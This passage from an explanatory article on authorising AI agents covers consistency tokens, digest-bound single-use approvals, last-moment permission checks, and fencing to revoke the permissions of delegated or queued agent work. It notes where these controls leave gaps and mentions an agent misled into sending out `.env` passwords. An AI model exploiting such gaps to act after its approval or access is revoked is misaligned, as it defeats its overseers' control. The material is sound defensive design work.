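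#### Zanzibar's consistency tokens

Google's authorisation service, Zanzibar, solved a related problem before today's agents existed. Suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a document, and a colleague then adds confidential text. A server that still has the old list of readers might show Bob the new text.

To prevent this, the application obtains a token representing a point in time from Zanzibar when the document's content changes, and stores the token with the new version. When somebody later asks to read the document, the application sends the token back, and Zanzibar has to use permission data at least as recent as that time. Bob was removed before the new text was added, so the check takes his removal into account.

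Shajari cites Zanzibar as a precedent for keeping permission changes and content in a consistent order. Zanzibar's tokens are less strict than epochs because they let a server use slightly old permission data, as long as it is recent enough for the document. Bob might therefore still be able to open the earlier version for a short time after Alice removes him. This is often acceptable because he could already have read that version. It wouldn't be acceptable for a payment, where the latest permission matters even if the account details haven't changed.

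### Binding approval to one exact action

A digest, the kind of fingerprint used for cache keys, can also tie an approval to a particular action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that converts a proposed action into a standard form, computes its digest, and issues a signed approval containing that digest, the policy version, a digest of the system's state and an expiry time. The program that runs the action refuses it if the approval has expired or any of the other values no longer matches.

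The standard form prevents trivial differences from requiring a new approval. In Fatmi's example, three requests to send the same email get the same digest even though one lists the fields in a different order and another adds a space and an empty field. But the conversion must not remove anything that matters. In some programming languages, for example, spaces can change what a program does, even though an extra space at the end of an email is harmless.

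The digest detects changes only to the content it covers. If the developer approves `npm publish` after reviewing her library and the agent then changes one of the files, a digest of the library's contents would no longer match, but a digest of the command alone still would. As with a detailed cache key, including more content in the digest makes the approval safer but harder to reuse.

A single-use grant also requires that an approval work only once. Faramesh records which digests it has already handled, and in a test with a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers, none caused a second execution. This would stop an agent from paying the same bill twice because of a retry. But the developer's agent has good reason to run `npm test` again after correcting the code, and the command would have the same digest. Each intended run therefore needs its own identifier, and any retry of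 that run must reuse it.

Fatmi's checks added a median delay of 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds, excluding time spent waiting for a person to approve the action. None of 50,000 attempts to use an approval from an outdated policy succeeded. Fatmi ran these tests on a single workstation against a chosen list of attacks, so the results don't show how the system would perform against an attacker looking for other weaknesses.

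### Checking again just before the effect

Even an exact, current approval can become invalid while the action is waiting to run. A second check shortly before the effect catches many such changes, but how much protection it gives depends on where it takes place. Shajari distinguishes several arrangements, including these:

| Where the last check takes place | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the system accepts the request | the permission changes while the action waits in a queue |
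| Just before a call to an outside service | the permission changes while the call is on its way |
| At the outside service, as it accepts the action | the service's information about the permission is out of date |
| In the same database transaction as the change | effects outside that database have no such protection |

A transaction makes the check and the change one indivisible step. The revision check that Zhang and colleagues added before file writes also needs to happen in one indivisible step with the write. Otherwise, another session can save a change after the program compares the revision but before it writes the file.

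Outside services often don't offer such a step. A harness can check the developer's permission just before uploading a library, but unless the registry also checks it, a revocation during the upload may come too late.

The last check doesn't always have to repeat the whole decision. Asking a model judge again takes several seconds, while comparing a version number and a digest takes milliseconds or less. The comparison may be enough for routine actions. A full check is easier to justify before making a large payment or releasing a library, because these actions are rare and a mistake could do a lot of harm.

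### Delegated agents and queued work

Suppose the developer realises that her agent has been misled and stops it. The harness confirms the cancellation, the agent's process ends, and she revokes its credential. But the agent may already have handed part of the work to another agent, scheduled a job for the evening or queued an upload.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of the developer's three steps reliably stops this work. A confirmed cancellation may mean only that a service has received the request to stop. Ending one process doesn't affect a process on another machine. Revoking a credential may leave credentials derived from it valid, and a service that has already accepted a job may not check the credential again.

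Their solution is to retire the original permission everywhere that it could still take effect:

1. A central record marks the permission as retired, so nobody can use it to grant new permissions.
2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a fence, which is a check that rejects any later action relying on the retired permission.
3. Each service reports which actions it accepted before the fence, what work remains open, and which messages it has sent and received.
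4. A coordinator matches the messages sent with those received.

The last step is necessary because jobs can be in transit between services. One service might report that it has no outgoing jobs just before it sends one, and another might report that it has no incoming jobs just before that job arrives. The job could then still run even though both reports were true when they were made.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases. In two, the system only cancelled the task, and an action already under way still took effect after the confirmation. The same happened in a third case, where the system had retired the permission in the central record but had no fence in place. With both a retired permission and a fence, the system rejected the late action, even after a restart. The tests used local processes and no real outside services, so they support the explanation of why fences matter but don't show how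 the method would work across several companies' systems.

Stopping every delegated agent would be simpler, but it could interrupt legitimate work. For example, an agent might be working for both the developer and a colleague. Under Zhu and Wang's method, that agent can continue a job if the colleague's permission alone is sufficient and the system explicitly switches the job to that permission. A job that requires both people's permission has to stop.

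Zhu and Wang's method also requires every service involved to cooperate. If a service can't install a fence or report on its remaining work, the coordinator must report that the outcome is unknown. It can't treat a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

A fence can't reverse an action that a service accepted earlier. Zhu and Wang's system records such actions, but compensating for one, such as by refunding a payment, needs its own authorisation. Disclosed information is even harder to recover. If the agent has already sent out the passwords in `.env`, the developer has to change them, because revoking the agent's access won't stop the recipient from using them.
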